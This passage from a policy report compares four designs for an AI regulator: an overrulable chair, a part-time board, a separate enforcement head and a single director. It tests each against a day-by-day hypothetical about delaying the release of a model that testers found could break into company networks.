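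Suppose the developer applies on day 0 and may release the model on day 31 unless the regulator has ordered a delay. On day 20 the staff testers report that the model can break into company networks even with its safeguards on, and they advise a 60-day delay to fix and retest it. The chair and one ally want to clear the model now. The other three members agree with the testers. A binding decision needs three votes, and the commission's secretary answers to a majority of the members.

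If the model needed three votes before it could go on sale, the three opponents would block it by doing nothing. Letting the developer go ahead on day 31 is a harder test because the majority has to act before then.

### A chief executive whom the majority can overrule

The first design has five full-time members and a chair who runs the staff, as at the NRC. It adds the rights proposed earlier, which let every member see test results when the chair does and let any two members force a vote.

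All five members receive the testers' report on day 20. The chair doesn't schedule a vote, so on day 21 two of the three opponents ask the secretary for one. Under the earlier timetable for short documents, the vote would close 40 days after the request, a month after the model could go on sale, so clearance cases need a faster rule. Suppose a remote vote closes after three days, but any member can move it to a closed meeting held within seven days of the request.

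If nobody moves the vote to a meeting, it closes on day 24 with three votes for delay and two against. The chair has until the end of day 25 to sign the order. If the chair refuses, the secretary signs it on day 26. If the chair moves the vote to a meeting, the members vote on day 28 and the secretary signs the order on day 30, one day before the model could have gone on sale.

That margin is too small. If the testers had reported on day 24, the chair could have let the 30 days expire by asking for a meeting. The statute should pause the 30 days whenever someone moves a clearance vote to a meeting. It should also require the testers to attach a draft order to their report, because they work for the chair, who could otherwise assign them other work.

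This design suits a regulator with a lot of policy still to write. Full-time members have time to draft and argue over rules, and one person can organise a new staff. It also fits most easily into American law, since Congress and federal agencies already know the form. But it depends on members being willing to oppose the chair in the middle of a case, and the CPSC's quarrel over its operating plan shows how unpleasant such opposition can become.

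### A part-time board and a professional chief executive

In the second design, five part-time members appoint a chief executive who runs the staff and has no vote. The chair leads meetings but has no authority over the staff. Ofcom and the California Privacy Protection Agency have similar arrangements.

The board can't meet for every model, so it adopts a standing rule. The chief executive may follow the testers' advice, whether they recommend clearance or delay, but if the chief executive disagrees with them, the board must decide.

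The report goes to the chief executive and all five members on day 20. If the chief executive agrees with the testers, the developer receives a signed delay order on day 21. The chair and the ally can ask the board to review the order, but the order stays in force during the review, and they lose three to two. The chair's opinion therefore matters much less than in the first design.

If the chief executive also wants to clear the model, the board has to vote. It meets by day 28, and the chief executive must sign by the next day. Otherwise, the secretary signs on day 30. The three members who favour delay all have other jobs, and each has to read a technical report and attend a meeting within a week. If one of them misses the vote, the board splits two to two and the developer releases the model on day 31.

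Part-time members could probably handle the workload. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If each submitted four models a year and the chief executive disagreed with the testers on one in five models, the board would have four contested clearances a year.

Conflicts of interest would be a bigger problem. Part-time members keep other jobs, and many people who understand frontier models work for developers or have invested in them. University researchers and retired engineers would be safer choices, though some depend on developers for grants or access to models.

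The design fits recurring, mostly technical decisions because the board can settle the criteria in advance. It would be safest in a country or state whose law can protect a chief executive from political dismissal.

### A separate enforcement head and a judging panel

The third design separates the people who bring cases from those who decide them. The president appoints an enforcement head, who directs the testers and decides whether to object to a release, as the NLRB's general counsel decides which charges to bring. The four members other than the chair form a panel that decides clearances. The chair runs the remaining staff but has no vote on clearances. This is a small version of the CNIL's arrangement.

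On day 20 the report goes only to the enforcement head, because members who will judge the case shouldn't discuss it privately with the people who prepared the case. The head files an objection on day 22, which suspends the release for up to 30 days. The panel and the developer then receive the same evidence. If the developer has ten days to answer, the panel could hold a hearing on day 36 and decide on day 43. The panel votes three to one for delay, and its presiding member signs the order.

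This takes about two weeks longer than the first design, but the model can't go on sale while the panel works. The developer also gets a proper chance to dispute the test. The Institute for Law & AI complained that the government had recently acted against an AI company with "no due process" and under legal powers never designed for frontier models. A hearing would address the complaint about due process.

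The weakness of this design is that it relies on the enforcement head to file. If the head agrees with the chair and files nothing, the model goes on sale on day 31, and the three members who would have stopped it may never see the report. A drafter can prevent this by requiring that the file go to the panel automatically whenever the testers advise delay, with the enforcement head still arguing the case.

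A separate panel is most useful for large fines and revoked licences, where the facts are in dispute and a delay of a few weeks doesn't matter. It is also more useful once the regulator has enough experts to staff both sides of a case. A legislature could use either of the first two designs for clearances and reserve a panel without the chair for contested fines.

### How the results compare

The table adds a single director, who makes every decision alone.

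| | Overrulable chair | Part-time board | Separate enforcement head | Single director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report on day 20 | All five members | Chief executive and all five members | Enforcement head | Director |
| Who calls the vote | Secretary, when two members ask | Secretary, if the chief executive disagrees with the testers | Enforcement head, by filing an objection | Nobody |
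| Result if everyone takes part | 3–2 for delay | Delay, by order or by a 3–2 vote | 3–1 for delay | Whatever the director prefers |
| Who signs | Chair, or secretary if the chair refuses | Chief executive, or secretary | Panel's presiding member | Director |
| When the developer receives the order | Day 26 to 30 if the chair refuses to sign | Day 21 to 30 | Day 43, with the release suspended from day 22 | Day 21, if the director wants a delay |

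All three multi-member designs reach the majority's result, and the first two can do so before day 31. But when the delay depends on a vote, all three opponents of release have to vote for it. If the president dismissed one of them on day 22, the delay would get only two votes and fail. A part-time board is safer if its chief executive signed a delay order on day 21. The chair and the ally would then need a third vote to overturn the order, so dismissing one opponent would not be enough.

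The default matters more here than the regulator's structure. Suppose the law instead prohibited release until three members voted for clearance. The chair and the ally would still have only two votes, however many opponents the president dismissed, so the Senate would have to confirm a new member before the model could be cleared. With a single director, the president could dismiss the director and probably name an acting one who would clear the model that week.

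This is the best remaining argument for a federal commission after Trump v. Slaughter. But a commission without a quorum could not clear any models, and some federal boards have gone years without one. The statute could let a developer ask a court for clearance after, say, 90 days without a quorum. The court would need the testers' report and the power to appoint its own expert.

The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a plan with the opposite default. Under that plan, CAISI would test every frontier model but could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute argues that the testing requirement would then bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests on time. The same is true of the 30-day limit in this case. The clock should therefore start only when the developer has given the testers full access, and the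 members should be able to extend it once if the tests are late.

### When a single director would do better

A single director is the better choice if the regulator mainly collects incident reports, licenses auditors and publishes standards. These tasks need consistent management more than debate, and a commission could spend its first year arguing about procedure. The FRONTIER Act mostly assigns work of this kind, for which an Under Secretary is a reasonable choice. The Act's emergency powers are harder to defend, since the Secretary can use them for 45 days without anyone else's agreement.

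Recruitment also favours a director. A five-member commission of the kind described in this report needs five qualified members and at least five technical advisers, in addition to its testers. If only a few dozen people with the right experience would take a government job, most of them would be more useful as testers than as commission members.

A director is also easier to replace, because a department can usually name an acting official the same day, while a commission without a quorum has to wait for the Senate to confirm a new member. If an AI regulator had to respond to several incidents a month, a long vacancy on a commission could do more harm than a mediocre director.

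Since Trump v. Slaughter, the main advantages of a federal commission over a single director are that more people review the evidence, members can dissent publicly, and decisions require a set number of votes. If a legislature doesn't intend to give members access to test results or a way to force a vote, it would gain very little from having them, because it would pay five salaries and the chair would still make the decision.

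In the clearance case, however, the director's advantages are also dangerous. A director who disagreed with its testers could clear the model on day 21 without anyone outside the office knowing that the testers had advised against it. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. Testers can estimate how often a model breaks into a network, but deciding how many cured diseases would justify a small risk of mass deaths is a value judgement. Reasonable people will differ on it, and a vote at least makes the disagreement visible.

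A drafter who chooses a director can copy some of a commission's safeguards. The law could require a written reason and a seven-day delay of the release whenever the director overrules the testers. The testers' recommendation and the director's reason would go at once to the regulator's inspector general and the legislature's oversight committees. In the example, the committees would receive both documents on day 21, a week before the earliest possible release. They couldn't stop the release, but they could question the director, and the developer might decide to wait.

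The law could also put the director under a five-member expert panel whose only power would be to delay any release for 30 days if four members agreed with the testers. The FRONTIER Act already allows panels to advise the Under Secretary on auditors' licences. The new panel would meet only for disputed models, so its members wouldn't need their own staff or a share in running the agency.

A legislature could start with a director who sets up the testing programme and handles incident reports, and create a commission only when it gives the regulator the power to block a release. If it waits until the regulator is already using that power, the director, and any developers who get on well with the director, will have a reason to oppose the change. The first statute should therefore delay the power to block a release until three commission members have taken office.
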